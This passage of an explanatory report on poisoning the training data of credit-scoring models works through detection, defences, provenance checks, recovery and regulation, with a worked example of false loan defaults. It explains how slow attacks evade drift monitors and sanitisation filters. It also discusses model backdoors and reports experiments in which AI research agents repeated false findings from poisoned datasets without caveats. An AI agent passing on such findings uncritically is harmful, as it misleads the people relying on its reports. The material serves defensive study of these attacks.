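This is less than 1/300 of the lowest alarm level. For the PSI to reach 0.1, the area's share would have to rise to about 8.6%, which would take about 7,200 false records. PSI calculated on features also doesn't take labels into account. An attacker could double the area's default rate by relabelling 200 of its repaid loans as defaults, and the PSI would still be exactly zero.

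Du Pisanie and colleagues discuss several alternatives, three of which appear below with the values they would take here.

| Measure | Value for the area | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.0003 | 0.1 |
| Weighted effect size (shift in each share, relative to its natural spread) | 0.017 | 0.1 |
| Overlap (how much of the two distributions coincides) | 99.8% | None proposed |
| Largest relative change in any group's share | 12% | Set by the lender |

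A lender that set a 10% threshold for the last measure would get an alarm. But du Pisanie and colleagues warn that this measure flags small groups too easily. If the lender's 100,000 records were spread over 1,000 areas, with about 100 in each, chance alone would typically change the most extreme area's share by more than 30%.

Ordinary significance tests are also too sensitive. With 100,250 new records, the rise in the area's share is 5.5 standard deviations more than chance would explain, but harmless changes produce strong results too. In one of the review's examples, the share of men in a sample of 100,000 rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test gives a p-value of 0.15%, although hardly any lender would care about the difference.

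### Default rates by segment

The false loans change the area's default rate much more than they change its share of the records. To see what a monthly test would find, suppose the 100,000 genuine loans arrive evenly over the same 24 months as the 250 false ones. The lender knows from earlier years that 10% of loans in the area default, compared with 5.1% of all loans. In n loans with a true default rate of r, the number of defaults has a standard deviation of √(n r (1 − r)), which gives the last column below.

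| | Loans in a month | Defaults expected | Defaults recorded | Excess in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole portfolio | 4,177 | 213 | 223 | 0.7 |
| The area | 94 | 9.4 | 18.8 | 3.2 |
| Self-employed people in the area | 23 | 2.3 | 11.7 | 6.5 |

The bottom row applies if all the false borrowers are self-employed. Nobody would notice an excess of 0.7 standard deviations in the whole portfolio, but 3.2 in one area is worth investigating. For self-employed residents, chance would produce 12 defaults in 23 loans only about once in two million months.

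A lender that tests many segments will also get false alarms. Under a normal distribution, the chance of an excess above 3.2 standard deviations is about 0.06%, so 1,000 segments would produce roughly 0.6 false alarms a month. For segments as small as this area, the real figure is closer to two, because small counts reach extreme values more often than a normal distribution implies.

The lender could reduce the false alarms by acting only when a segment crosses the line two months in a row. Chance alone would then cause an alarm about once every 17 years across 1,000 segments. The poisoned area would cross the line in about half of all months, so it would take six months on average to set off the alarm.

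These figures assume that genuine default rates stay constant. But a factory closure could also double a town's defaults, so the lender would have to check whether the loans that triggered an alarm exist.

The greater difficulty is knowing which segments to test. A lender with 500 postal areas, ten employment types and ten income bands has 50,000 combinations, which would average two loans each in 24 months. Most would be too small to test. An attacker who knew which segments the lender tests could target a combination outside them, although some of the excess would still appear in the larger segments that contain it.

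### Slow attacks and the choice of baseline

A patient attacker could add three false defaults a month instead of ten. After 24 months, the area would have 272 recorded defaults in 2,072 loans, or 13.1%, and a lender with a 12% cut-off would refuse the typical resident. Each month's excess would be only about one standard deviation.

If the lender compares each month with the average of the previous 12, the false records gradually become part of this rolling baseline. By the second year, the lender would expect three extra defaults a month and see no excess. Even the attack with ten a month would no longer show up in this test after a year.

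False records do not change a baseline fixed before the attack, so the lender can add up each month's excess defaults over that baseline. The total grows by about 2.7 defaults a month, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of the number of months. By the 11th month, the total is 3.2 standard deviations above what the lender expected.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a standard way to automate this. The lender updates a score every month:

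Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − eₜ − a)

Here x is the number of recorded defaults, e is the number expected from the baseline, and a is an allowance for ordinary variation. An alarm goes off when S passes a chosen level. S cannot fall below zero, so a run of good months cannot offset a later rise. If the allowance is half a standard deviation and the alarm level is five standard deviations, both common choices, the slow attack would trigger an alarm after an average of ten or eleven months. Across 1,000 segments, the lender would get about one false alarm a month, and somewhat more if the segments are small.

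Genuine changes in the default rate also accumulate against a fixed baseline. Over 24 months, the 250 false defaults add up to an excess of 3.4 standard deviations even in the whole portfolio, but a rise of a quarter of a percentage point in the national default rate would have the same effect. Comparing the area with the rest of the portfolio helps, because a recession raises defaults in both. The lender will eventually have to update the baseline, and if it uses poisoned data, the new baseline will include the false defaults.

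Retraining can unintentionally bring false records into the baseline, because PSI compares new data with the sample used to build the current model. A lender that compares each model only with the previous one has the same problem. In the original worked example, where all the genuine loans are already in the file, the four six-monthly retrainings raise the area's weight by 0.27, 0.21, 0.18 and 0.15. These increases add up to 0.81, more than ten times the standard error of the original weight.

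Security researchers call gradual contamination of this kind a "boiling frog" attack. In their study of linear regression, Jagielski and colleagues mention a defence that trains many small models and compares them over time. It relies on the attacker controlling the data for only a limited period, so it might not help against someone who has been adding false loans for two years.

### Removing suspicious records

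Data sanitisation means removing suspicious records before or during training. According to Cinà and colleagues, it usually relies on the assumption that a poisoned record must look very different from others with the same label to change the model much. Attackers can evade such filters with records that look more normal, but these do less damage.

The attacker in the worked example barely faces this trade-off, because none of his false records is odd on its own. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang have shown more generally that attackers can defeat data sanitisation if they plan for it.

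Jagielski and colleagues developed a defence called TRIM, which looks for the records that fit the model worst:

1. The user tells the software how many of the records are genuine. Call this number n.
2. The software picks n records at random and fits the model to them.
3. It calculates the model's error on every record and keeps the n records with the smallest errors.
4. It fits the model again to those records and returns to step 3, until the total error stops falling.

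In experiments on LendingClub loans, TRIM kept the mean squared error within 1% of that of a model trained only on genuine data. It did equally well on the medical and housing data, while older methods sometimes did worse than no defence. Jagielski and colleagues prove that TRIM always stops, although it may not find the best selection of records. They also prove that if it does find the best selection, and the attacker has added 20 false records for every 100 genuine ones, the error of an ordinary linear regression on at least 80% of the genuine records is at most 1.25 times the error of the clean model.

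The loan result is weak evidence about models that predict default, because it concerned interest rates. The attacks generally started from false records with extreme rates, which would stand out once the model fitted the genuine loans. Default is a yes-or-no outcome, and a model that predicts most people will repay has a high error on any default, including a genuine one. The usual error for one record is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the recorded outcome. In the worked example's one-feature regression, a genuine default outside the area has an error of 3.0 (−log 0.05), but a false default inside it has an error of only 1.6 (−log 0.20).

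If the lender ran TRIM on the assumption that 250 records were false, TRIM would therefore discard 250 genuine defaults from outside the area and keep all the false ones. The weight on the area would rise slightly, from 1.56 to 1.61. In practice, the lender would have to guess the number of false records. If it guessed 5,000, TRIM would discard every default outside the area.

Cinà and colleagues describe another method, which limits how much any one record can change the model's weights during training. It would have a similar problem here, because a record's effect in a logistic regression depends on the gap between its label and the model's estimate. That gap is larger for a genuine default elsewhere (0.95) than for a false one in the area (0.80).

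Reject on negative impact, or RONI, trains a model with and without a given record and drops the record if including it makes predictions on held-out data worse. This had some success with spam filters, where an attacker can put a whole dictionary into one email. But Jagielski and colleagues consider it unsuitable when each record has little effect, and in one of their tests it left the error 18% higher than with no defence.

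In the worked example, removing one false default would lower the area's rate from 20.00% to 19.96%. If the held-out records came from the same feed, RONI would even measure this as a loss of accuracy. A lender might do better to leave out a whole group of records at once, such as a month's purchased loans in one area, and test the result on loans it made itself.

### Finding the records behind a decision

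Influence functions estimate how the model would change if the lender removed a particular training record, without the cost of retraining. For a model fitted by minimising a total error, the change in the weights is approximately

H⁻¹ g

where g is the gradient of that record's error (how it changes as the weights change) and H measures how sharply the total error curves around the fitted weights. The lender can use this to rank all the training records by how much each one contributed to a refusal.

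If the one-feature regression refuses a resident, the area's 450 recorded defaults would top the list. Removing any one lowers the log-odds of default by about 1/450, or 0.0022. All 450 tie because the method does not distinguish false defaults from genuine ones. It still narrows the search from 100,250 records to 450, of which 56% are false. With a tree that separates self-employed residents from the rest, 280 defaults would top the list, 89% of them false.

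The estimates become less accurate when the lender removes many records together. Adding up the individual effects of all 250 false defaults gives a fall of 0.56 in the log-odds, but retraining without them would give a fall of 0.81. Influence functions are also less reliable for large neural networks, as Jagielski and colleagues note in their study of attacks on single groups. Attackers can also use influence functions to work out which changes to the training data would do the most damage.

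### Comparing models and testing their decisions

A lender can run a second model, often called a challenger, alongside the main one and see where they disagree. O'Reilly's *Proposals for model vulnerability and security* suggests comparing a complex model with a simple, transparent one or with a model trained on trusted data, and having a person review the cases where the two strongly disagree. The article is a practitioner's list of ideas and reports no tests of them.

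Using a simple model gives limited protection on its own. If a regression and a tree both use postal area and learn from the same poisoned file, both will estimate the area's average risk at 20%. But if the false borrowers were all self-employed, the tree's estimate for self-employed residents would be more than twice the regression's, and that gap would draw attention to the right group.

A more useful check compares the new model with one trained before the attack. Before releasing the new version, the lender can run both on last year's applications and count the changed decisions in each area. Suppose one area had 1,400 applications, and the old model approves 70% of them while the new one approves 40%. The new model would approve 420 fewer applications there, with almost no change elsewhere. The lender could run this test without waiting for new repayment outcomes. But a real rise in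 defaults in that area would produce the same pattern, and the difference would be smaller if the older model had already learned from some false records.

O'Reilly also recommends residual analysis, which means looking for patterns in the model's errors. On the training data, the lender would find nothing unusual in the area, because the model's average estimate there already matches the recorded default rate. To find a pattern, the lender would have to calculate the older model's errors on the new records, which amounts to the segment test described earlier.

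Tools that explain individual decisions divide an applicant's score among the features. For a resident of the postal area, such a tool would show that the area now adds 1.56 to the log-odds of default, where it used to add 0.75. The new figure describes the model correctly, but a reviewer without the earlier one might simply conclude that the area is risky.

O'Reilly also suggests fair-lending tests, which many banks already run. As shown earlier, a lender could refuse everyone in the area and still meet the four-fifths rule overall. Repeating the test inside the area would not help either, because the model treats minority residents and their neighbours alike. The lender would have to compare residents with people elsewhere who have the same income, debts and payment history. Part of any gap would be justified, because the area really is riskier, but the lender cannot tell how much of it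 is without reliable repayment records.

### Defences against attacks on one group

Jagielski and colleagues tested several defences against their attacks on single groups, using photographs of faces instead of loan or income data. The defences included TRIM and SEVER, which removes records that bias the direction in which training adjusts the weights. The table shows how many percentage points the attacks added to the error rate, averaged over the four groups reported at each level.

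| False records per genuine member | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.0 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 19.0 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 12.3 | 17.5 |

Both defences helped on average, but a defender could not have relied on either to protect a particular group. With two false records per member, TRIM eliminated a 48-point rise in one group's error rate. In another group, the rise was 26 points with TRIM and 24 without it.

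The researchers also tested two defences against backdoors. Activation clustering, which groups records by the values they produce inside a neural network, found all the false records in one test, but it also discarded about a quarter of the training data. The damage to the group fell only from 22 to 19 points, and the error rate elsewhere rose by 3.8 points. Spectral signatures, which looks for records that stand out in those internal values, found 45% of the false records, and the damage grew to 29 points.

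Jagielski and colleagues proved that such attacks can succeed, but they point out that the proof covers only automatic defences. A defender who knows which groups are at risk could check the model against carefully labelled data on those groups. A lender could use a set of its own loans in each postal area, with outcomes it observed itself.

### Guarantees by majority vote

Some defences guarantee that a limited number of false records cannot change a decision. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into parts, train a separate model on each part, and let the models vote. A fixed formula assigns each record to a part using only that record's contents, so adding false records does not change which part the others go to. Each inserted record enters one part and can change at most one vote. As *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data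 Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains, the decision cannot change until the attacker has inserted enough records to overturn the majority.

If A models vote to approve an applicant and B vote to refuse, each vote that switches from approval to refusal narrows the gap by two. The approval is therefore safe against (A − B)/2 inserted records, rounded down, if a tie counts as approval. If a tie counts as refusal, the gap has to be one vote larger to protect against the same number of records.

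The fictional lender would need at least 501 models that all agree to be safe against 250 false records however ties are decided. Each model would learn from about 200 loans, including ten defaults, and four or five of the loans would come from the poisoned area. No lender could build a useful credit model from so little data. If only 60% of the models agreed, the lender would need about 2,500 of them, each learning from 40 loans, including two defaults.

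This is far from normal practice. The FDIC describes a minimum sample of 1,000 defaults for each model, so the lender's file would be enough for five models, which could tolerate at most two false records.

The method works better on easy tasks. Levine and Feizi divided 60,000 images of handwritten digits among 1,200 models, so that each trained on about 50. The models together classified 96% of test images correctly, and for half the test images the guarantee covered up to 448 inserted or removed training images. On a harder set of 50,000 photographs, 50 models reached 70% accuracy, and the guarantee covered only up to nine such changes. With 1,000 models, accuracy fell to 45%. Predicting default is probably closer to the harder task, since people who repay and people who default often have similar credit files.

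A later version, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), lets each part of the data help train several models. A lender might gain more by putting all the loans from one furnisher in the same part. A sham company could then change only one vote, however many defaults it reported. The lender would need to know which furnisher reported each loan.

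### Hidden backdoors in finished models

Some recent work on defence looks for backdoors in trained models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a research programme launched in 2019 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The programme focused on finished models because organisations often get them from outside and cannot see the training data. It did not cover methods for finding poisoned records in a dataset.

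The teams found two main ways to detect a backdoor. The first, looking for statistical anomalies in the model's weights, is fast and works best on small models when the tester has other models for comparison. The second, searching for an input pattern that triggers the hidden behaviour, takes more computing power but was arguably more successful in the programme's tests. Methods that worked on images often failed on language, so there is little reason to assume they would work on credit data. Reese and colleagues also report that nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance.

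In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find. The result matters to lenders that buy finished models or scores from a vendor, but it does not apply to an attacker who can only add false loans to a data feed, because in that case the lender trains the model.

The attack in the worked example also has no hidden trigger. A search for the smallest change that would turn a refusal into an approval might return "a different postal area", but it would return the same answer for an area where the risk was genuine. Reese and colleagues describe a similar problem with what they call natural Trojans, which arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. Testing the model can reveal that it relies on a shortcut, but a lender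 has to check the loans themselves to find out whether the recorded defaults in an area are real.

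## Tracing records to their source: provenance checks and recovery

A lender that sees a doubled default rate in one area still has to find out whether the defaults happened. It can narrow the search by splitting the records by supplier. To do this, it needs the records' provenance, which is a record of where each piece of data came from and every change made to it since.

Suppose the compromised supplier in the worked example provided 400 of the area's 2,000 genuine records, including 40 of the 200 genuine defaults. The 250 false defaults arrived in the same feed.

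| Source of the area's records | Records | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised supplier | 650 | 290 | 45% |
| All others | 1,600 | 160 | 10% |
| Total | 2,250 | 450 | 20% |

A factory closure could explain the 20% default rate in the bottom row, but it would raise the rate in every supplier's records, and here only one supplier's rate has risen. Comparing suppliers also requires no baseline from before the attack, so a patient attacker cannot defeat the comparison by contaminating one. In an average month, the supplier sends about 27 records from the area, 12 of them defaults. A 10% default rate would produce fewer than three. This excess is six standard deviations, compared with 3.2 for the area as a whole.

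Suppliers can also differ for honest reasons. One that collects loan histories from high-cost lenders will report more defaults everywhere, so the lender using the data should compare each supplier's default rate in the area with its rate elsewhere. If a supplier's borrowers default twice as often as other suppliers' borrowers in every area, and the others' rate in this area is 10%, then a rate of 20% would be normal but 45% would not.

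The split works only if each record is labeled with its true source. A lender that buys loan histories from a credit bureau may see only the bureau's name, even if the false loans came from one of the thousands of furnishers that report to it. If that bureau supplied all the area's records, the table would have a single row showing 20%.

Other suppliers also have to cover the same area. If the compromised supplier had sent 1,800 of the 2,000 genuine records, the default rate in its data would be 21%, compared with 10% in the 200 records from other suppliers. The lender would see that its sources disagree, but it might well trust the larger one.

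### Training with and without each source

Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, turned the comparison of sources into an automatic filter:

1. The user sets aside some trusted records, such as ones that staff have checked by hand.
2. The software groups the other records by origin, for example by the device or account that sent them.
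3. For each group, it trains one model with the group's records and one without them.
4. It tests both models on the trusted records. If the model without the group is more accurate, the software discards the group before moving on to the next.

RONI, described earlier, makes the same comparison for one record at a time. Judging a whole group together makes the effect of false records easier to see and takes far less computing. A lender with 20 suppliers would need a few dozen training runs instead of more than 100,000.

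The researchers tested the method on simulated networks of sensors. In the first test, 200 of 1,000 artificial records were false, which cut the accuracy of an undefended model by about 20% on average. The method needed at least 120 trusted records to do better than no defence, and with 280 it performed almost as well as a perfect filter. The second test used images of handwritten digits, with 20 false records put into a training set of 120. The method worked nearly perfectly with 150 trusted records. An improved version of RONI did worse in both tests.

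The researchers then varied the share of compromised devices in the first test. The table shows the model's accuracy when each device sent 50 records, where random guessing would score 50%.

| Devices compromised | No defence | Improved RONI | Provenance method | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 89% | 83% | 93% |
| 20% | 62% | 66% | 73% | 93% |
| 30% | 50% | 51% | 73% | 93% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 83% | 92% |
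| 70% | 50% | 50% | 56% | 91% |

The top row is closest to a lender with one bad supplier among ten, and there the method did slightly worse than no defence. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that false alarms can be very harmful, because each one discards all of an honest source's data. When half the devices were compromised, the method still helped if each device sent 50 records, but the researchers report that it did not help if each sent 100.

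The task in the experiments was also easier than a lender's would be. Each compromised device sent only false records, whereas the supplier in the worked example sends 400 genuine records from the area and many more from elsewhere. Dropping the supplier would lose all of these genuine records.

A second version of the method needs no trusted records. The software splits each source's records at random into a training half and a test half. To judge a source, it removes that source's records from both halves, so that the source cannot influence its own evaluation. In a small simulation with logistic regression, removing them from the test half was needed to catch the attack. Removing the false records from training alone appeared to lower the model's accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the test half still contained false records whose labels matched the poisoned model's predictions. When those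 were removed too, accuracy was 93%. The researchers left a fuller test of this version to later work.

Either version could miss an attack on a small segment because both evaluate a source by the model's overall accuracy. An ordinary classifier predicts whichever outcome is more likely. In the worked example's one-feature regression, the estimated probability of default for the area is 20% with the compromised supplier and 10% without it. Both are below 50%, so both models predict that everyone will repay, and their accuracy is identical. Both also rank the area's residents as riskier than everyone else, so their AUC is identical too, and the software would keep the false records.

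The lender could instead count each refusal at its 12% cut-off as a predicted default. This would expose the false records but also penalise honest suppliers. If an area's true default rate were 15%, an accurate model would refuse the typical applicant there, and 85% of those refusals would count as mistakes.

A better test compares predicted and actual defaults separately in each segment. Suppose the lender has 200 trusted loans in one segment. A model trained with the compromised supplier's data predicts 40 defaults, and a model trained without it predicts 20. If the true default rate is 10%, the actual number would normally be between 12 and 28, so the test would identify the supplier. With only 20 trusted loans, the models would predict four and two defaults, and chance could easily explain a difference of two.

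An attacker could also spread the false records over many sources. The New Jersey ring had at least 80 sham companies. If each of 80 companies reported about three of the 250 false defaults, removing any one company would lower the area's default rate only from 20.0% to 19.9%. Baracaldo and colleagues assume that sources act independently, and they leave collusion to future research. But their method can group records by any recorded trait, so a lender could group furnishers by business address or by the month they began reporting.

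### What hashes, signatures and logs prove

All these comparisons assume that the recorded origin is correct. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes protecting training data with cryptography instead of using machine learning to search for poisoned records. The usual tools are hashes, digital signatures and append-only logs.

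A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and changing a single digit in the file changes the code. The supplier signs a file with a secret key, and the lender checks the signature with the matching public key. In an append-only log, people can add new entries but can't alter or delete old ones unnoticed.

| Tool | What it proves | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is the same as when someone calculated the hash | Later changes to the file |
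| Digital signature | The holder of a certain key signed the file, and nobody has changed it since | Files from an impostor, and changes on the way |
| Append-only log | Which entries existed, and in what order | Attempts to rewrite old records |

None of these checks would expose the attack in the worked example. The attacker has write access to the supplier's system, so the false loans are already in the file when the supplier hashes and signs it. As Lessard and colleagues point out, a signature helps to show who made a statement but does not make the statement correct. Equifax, for example, could have put a valid signature on every wrong score it sent in 2022.

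The tools are more useful against a dishonest employee at the lender who relabels 200 repaid loans as defaults. The lender could hash each supplier's file on arrival and store the hashes where that employee cannot change them. Before training, it could rebuild the table from the original files and compare the two versions, which would reveal the 200 changed labels.

A lender also needs a consistent way to record where its data came from. *PROV-DM*, a general model from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. In lending, a monthly loan file would be an entity, the export that produced it an activity, and the furnisher responsible for it an agent. A lender can also use the model to record that one entity derives from another, such as a training table from twelve monthly files. PROV-DM belongs to a set of documents from April 2013,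 four of which became formal W3C recommendations, according to Dublin Core. Anyone can write a false entry in this format, so the records still need signatures and logs to protect them.

Industry standards for data provenance are newer. Cybersecurity Dive reported that 19 organisations, including American Express and Mastercard, wrote the first version of one set, published in July 2024. The standards body OASIS has since taken over the work and published a draft for comment, dated 7 May 2026 (OASIS, 2026). Its *Call for Participation* describes the aim as consistent tags for databases, tables and columns. These tags are too coarse for the split by supplier, because a tag on the column of repayment outcomes could list all the suppliers that contributed to it, but the lender needs to know which of them sent each of the 2,250 rows.

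In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand issued joint guidance on protecting the data used in AI systems. This guidance, the US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), recommends most of the tools above, including a signed, append-only database of changes. Whoever revises the data should sign the revised version and add it as a new entry. If the database fails its certificate check before a training run, the organisation should stop the run and audit the whole database.

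The guidance also advises organisations to consider asking suppliers to formally certify that their data contain no known compromised material. A supplier that hasn't noticed an intrusion could honestly certify data that have been compromised.

Some of the advice from the NSA and its partners would work badly against the attack in the worked example. They say that gradual changes are more likely to be natural drift, while abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. That may be true in general, but ten false defaults a month would look like drift. The agencies' remedies for drift include regular retraining on the latest data, which would train the model on the newest false defaults. They also suggest outnumbering poisoned records with clean ones, but the lender would need 9,000 more genuine loans in the area to do that.

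### Checking whether the loans exist

Checking whether a recorded default is real requires evidence from outside the supplier's file. The lender can ask for the loan agreement and proof that the borrower received the money, or try to contact the borrower. If a sham company reported the loan, it will confirm its own false record, so at least some of the evidence should come from another source, such as the bank that made the payment. Purchased loan histories may not include names, in which case the lender cannot do these checks itself and would need a contract that requires the supplier to arrange them.

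The number of records a lender must check depends heavily on where it looks. If it sampled at random from its whole training file, it would need to check about 1,200 records for a 95% chance of finding at least one false default. If it already suspected the affected area, checking four of the 450 defaults recorded there would give it a 96% chance. If it had also split those records by supplier, checking two of the 290 defaults from the compromised supplier would give it a 98% chance. Paperwork for genuine defaults can go missing, so a careful lender would check more than two records before accusing anyone.

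Comparing suppliers takes less effort, but it is a reliable check only if the suppliers are independent. Many furnishers report to more than one bureau. If a sham company sends the same false default to all three large bureaus, a lender that compares the bureaus will find that their records match. Lessard and colleagues describe a similar case in which two data providers return the same address because both copied it from the same filing. They propose recording whether apparently separate results share a source. A lender that followed this advice would count the three bureau entries as one report from one furnisher.

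Their paper is about merchant underwriting, in which a payment company decides whether to let a business accept cards. The New Jersey ring's sham companies obtained card terminals through this process. Much of the advice would also suit credit data, but the authors work for a company that sells such a system, and they present no results from using it. They suggest a 90-day trial in which the system would run alongside the existing process without affecting decisions. The trial would include tests such as giving the system two copies of one source to see whether it counts them as two confirmations.

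Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, provide some experimental evidence on comparing sources, though not from lending. They took public datasets on five social topics, such as discrimination in hiring, and made poisoned versions with invented trends and misleading descriptions. They then asked three AI agents, programs that can search for and analyse data on their own, to research each topic. In about half of the 450 runs, the agent reported the false finding without any caveat. It flagged a problem with the data in only 6% of runs.

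The researchers then had the agents audit each dataset's provenance. An agent looked for publications that used the dataset, signs of popularity such as downloads, statistical anomalies, disagreement with related datasets, and signs of deliberate manipulation. In 150 runs with this audit, no agent reported the false finding without a caveat, and the share that flagged the data rose to 77%. The agents still used the poisoned data in 40% of the runs.

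Disagreement with related datasets was the best predictor of whether an agent would rate a dataset as high-risk. A worse result on this check multiplied the odds of that rating by about 648, compared with 145 for statistical anomalies and about 30 for each of the checks on publications and popularity. But the agents based their ratings on these same audit results, so the figures show how the agents weighed the checks, not which check best distinguishes false data from genuine data.

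The poisoned datasets in these experiments were probably also easier to recognise than 250 ordinary-looking loans among 100,250 records. Many had false trends throughout, and the agents were told to look for manipulation during the audit. In three runs, the agents advised against using genuine data because it contained real anomalies. A language model judged most of the results, although its judgements agreed well with a human's on a 10% sample.

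In the experiments without the audit, agents that found both the original dataset and the poisoned one sometimes doubted the original, because the description of the poisoned version criticised the original's methods. Similarly, comparing two sources can show a lender that they disagree, but the lender may still trust the wrong one unless it checks some of the loans.

### Recovery after a discovery

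*Poison Forensics* (2021) studies how to trace a model's wrong decision back to the training records responsible for it, and adds that logs of each record's origin can then lead investigators to the source. In the worked example, influence functions would trace a resident's refusal to the area's 450 recorded defaults but would not separate the false defaults from the genuine ones. If every record listed its source, the lender would see that 64% of these defaults came from a supplier that provided 29% of the area's records.

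The lender has to keep making decisions while it investigates. If it has kept its earlier models, it can go back to the last one from before the attack. That model would be two years out of date, so it is only a stopgap.

The lender can then retrain without the compromised supplier's records, so it doesn't need to repair the poisoned model. The area's recorded default rate returns to 10% (160 defaults in 1,600 records), and its weight in the one-feature regression returns to 0.75. The estimate is only slightly less certain than before, because with 1,600 records the rate would usually fall between 8.5% and 11.5% by chance, compared with 8.7% and 11.3% with 2,000. The loss of certainty would be greater in a segment that only this supplier covered.

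Dated snapshots of the data, saved at each delivery and each retraining, may let the lender keep some of the supplier's genuine records. If investigators can establish when the intruder gained access, the lender can go back to the supplier's last delivery before then. It should rely on the date it received each record, because the attacker can give a false loan any opening date. Lessard and colleagues likewise recommend storing the date a fact was true separately from the date someone retrieved it.

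Snapshots also help against an attacker who changes old records. Relabelling 200 repaid loans in the area as defaults would leave the PSI at zero, but comparing two snapshots would show the 200 changes. Honest corrections change old records too, but those in one postal area would rarely all turn repaid loans into defaults.

False labels derived from the supplier's records can remain after the lender removes those records. In the worked example, the lender marked 500 refused residents as defaults because the poisoned model had scored them above the cut-off. These labels list the lender as their source. If they stay in the file after the supplier's records are removed, the area will still show 660 defaults in 2,100 records, or 31%, about three times the true rate. The lender therefore also needs to know which labels came from a model, and from which version. The lender can use the W3C provenance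 model to record that one piece of data was derived from another.

The lender also has to find the people it wrongly refused or overcharged. To do this, it needs each application as it stood at the time, along with the model version, score, cut-off and price. It can then run the corrected model on the old applications and list the decisions that change. With retraining every six months, the first poisoned model already estimated the area's default rate at 12.7%, above the 12% cut-off. Reviewing only the latest model's decisions would therefore miss refusals by earlier versions.

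The review should also extend beyond the area. If the false borrowers were all self-employed and the lender used a regression, it will have refused some self-employed people elsewhere too.

When a lender finds that it refused an applicant because of false data, it can tell her so, invite her to apply again and assess her with the corrected model. It may still refuse her, because she may have lost her job since then or borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. For borrowers it accepted but overcharged, the lender can recalculate the interest and refund the difference.

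The supplier's other customers also need to know. If they trained models on the same false defaults, they could still refuse residents whom the first lender now accepts. If the attacker attached the false loans to real people, the bureaus also have to delete those loans from their files and stop them from reappearing under another furnisher's name.

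## What supervisors and laws require of lenders and their data suppliers

A lender may not bother to check purchased loans voluntarily, because wrongly refusing a few hundred applicants costs it little. Supervisors and lawmakers in the United States, the European Union and Canada have issued rules on models, suppliers and credit data that could give it a reason to. None of the rules discussed here specifically requires anyone to confirm that the loans in a training file exist. The EU's AI Act comes closest because it explicitly covers data poisoning, but its requirements for credit models do not apply until 2 December 2027.

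### US guidance on models

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. It applies to statistical models and to AI models other than generative and agentic ones, so it covers both logistic regression and boosted trees. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models, and SR 26-2 has no section on credit scoring.

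The agencies say that a model's risk depends partly on the quality of its inputs. Testing may include a critical assessment of data quality, they write, and validation involves assessing how the developers selected their data. They also recognise that banks buy data, parameter values and complete models from vendors, often without seeing the underlying code or records. They say the same principles apply to these products, and that a bank should try to understand what data a vendor used to develop its model.

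SR 26-2 contains nothing about deliberately false records, and a bank could follow most of it without finding any. For example, the agencies mention testing a model on loans from a later period than the training data. If the records of those loans came from the same supplier, they would include false defaults too.

The agencies' advice to compare predictions with real outcomes is more promising. In the worked example, the poisoned regression predicted 88 defaults among the 1,000 safest residents, and about 41 occurred. That gap is about five standard deviations, so a bank that compared the two figures for this area would see that something was wrong. But if the bank looked only at its total of about 5,000 defaults, a shortfall of 47 could easily be due to chance. The agencies do not mention comparing predictions with outcomes segment by segment.

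SR 26-2 also has little legal force. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may matter to smaller ones that rely heavily on complex models. They will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound" practices, but the OCC and the FDIC set a higher threshold for acting on such practices in August, according to PwC's *OCC and FDIC MRA standards and Iran sanctions* (2026). Nonbank online lenders generally fall outside these agencies' supervision.

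The head of the American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance as necessary and practical, the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported. The agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI, so more guidance may follow.

### The proposed US guidance on suppliers

On 15 September 2026, the three agencies and the National Credit Union Administration published a proposal to replace the 2023 guidance on how banks manage outside suppliers. They extended the comment deadline from 16 November to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The 2023 guidance remains in effect until the agencies adopt a final version.

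The table compares the two texts on points that matter for a data supplier. It draws on summaries in Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), Mondaq's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updates To Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026), and National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Propose to Replace the 2023 Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

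| | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Which suppliers need closer oversight | Those that support "critical activities" | Those that could do serious harm and are materially likely to |
| Contract terms | 17 points to consider, including a right to audit | No generally expected terms |
| Inventory of suppliers | All of them | Banks may leave out low-risk ones |
| Suppliers' own suppliers | A point to consider in the contract | No presumption that the bank oversees them directly |

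Under the proposal, a bank would decide how closely to watch a data supplier based on what could go wrong and how likely it is. The risks include an attack on the supplier, so a poisoned feed might qualify. But the bank could reply that nobody has ever confirmed such a case, and that refusing loans to some residents would neither threaten its finances nor disrupt its operations. Examiners would have to give due consideration to that judgement if it was reasonable.

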